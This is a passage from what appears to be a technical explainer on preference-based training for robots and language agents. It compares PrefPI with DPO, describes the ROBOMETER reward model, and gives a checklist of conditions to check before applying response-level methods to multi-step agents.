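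Given the same number of labels, PrefPI changed the robot's behaviour more than DPO and three other methods did on two simulated tasks. On a third, a method that trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning changed the behaviour more than PrefPI did and had a higher success rate. The simulated tests selected attempts by a fixed criterion, such as height or speed, but people with less definite wishes may choose less consistently.

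Reward models for robots can also learn from comparisons that are labelled automatically. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. They paired an expert's run with a failed one, a run that follows the instruction with one that does something else, and a normal video with one that is partly rewound. The model learns to pick the better video and to estimate progress at each frame. It was 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier models at telling successful runs from poorer ones. These labels are easy to produce and mostly reliable for task success, but they don't show how a particular user would like the robot to do the task, such as how to carry a cup.

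### What to check before reusing a response-level method

DPO on two responses to a prompt depends on conditions that can easily fail when an agent acts over many steps. The first condition to check is that both sides of a pair share a context. Two agents given the same instruction have different contexts if one has already read a useful file, or if one is a robot standing closer to the table. For a language agent, a practitioner can compare the full inputs, including tool results, stored memory and any hints used to generate the data. If the contexts differ, fitting a reward model to outcomes is safer than comparing log ratios directly.

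A practitioner can measure transition noise by restoring one state, repeating the same action ten times and letting the same policy finish each run. Some variation will come from the policy's later choices, so it helps to hold those constant where possible. If the results still vary widely, the practitioner should score each outcome and average the scores before deciding which action is better. The loss should also leave out text written by users and tools, because the policy doesn't choose it.

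Both runs in a comparison should reach the end of the task, or at least a point where their remaining prospects are equal. If they don't, the program can continue both runs, or labellers can judge how promising each one looks and the training method can treat those judgments as advantages. Comparing the length of the training runs with the length expected in use also helps, because an agent trained only on eight-step examples may not stop at the right time once it reaches step 15.

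Finally, the practitioner should find out what a reset restores. An agent that sends emails, for example, needs a test mailbox that the program can restore along with the transcript. If the system can return only to the start of a task, the practitioner can still compare groups of complete attempts. If it can't return even to the start, the pairs will come from different situations, and the method has to account for the value of each situation.
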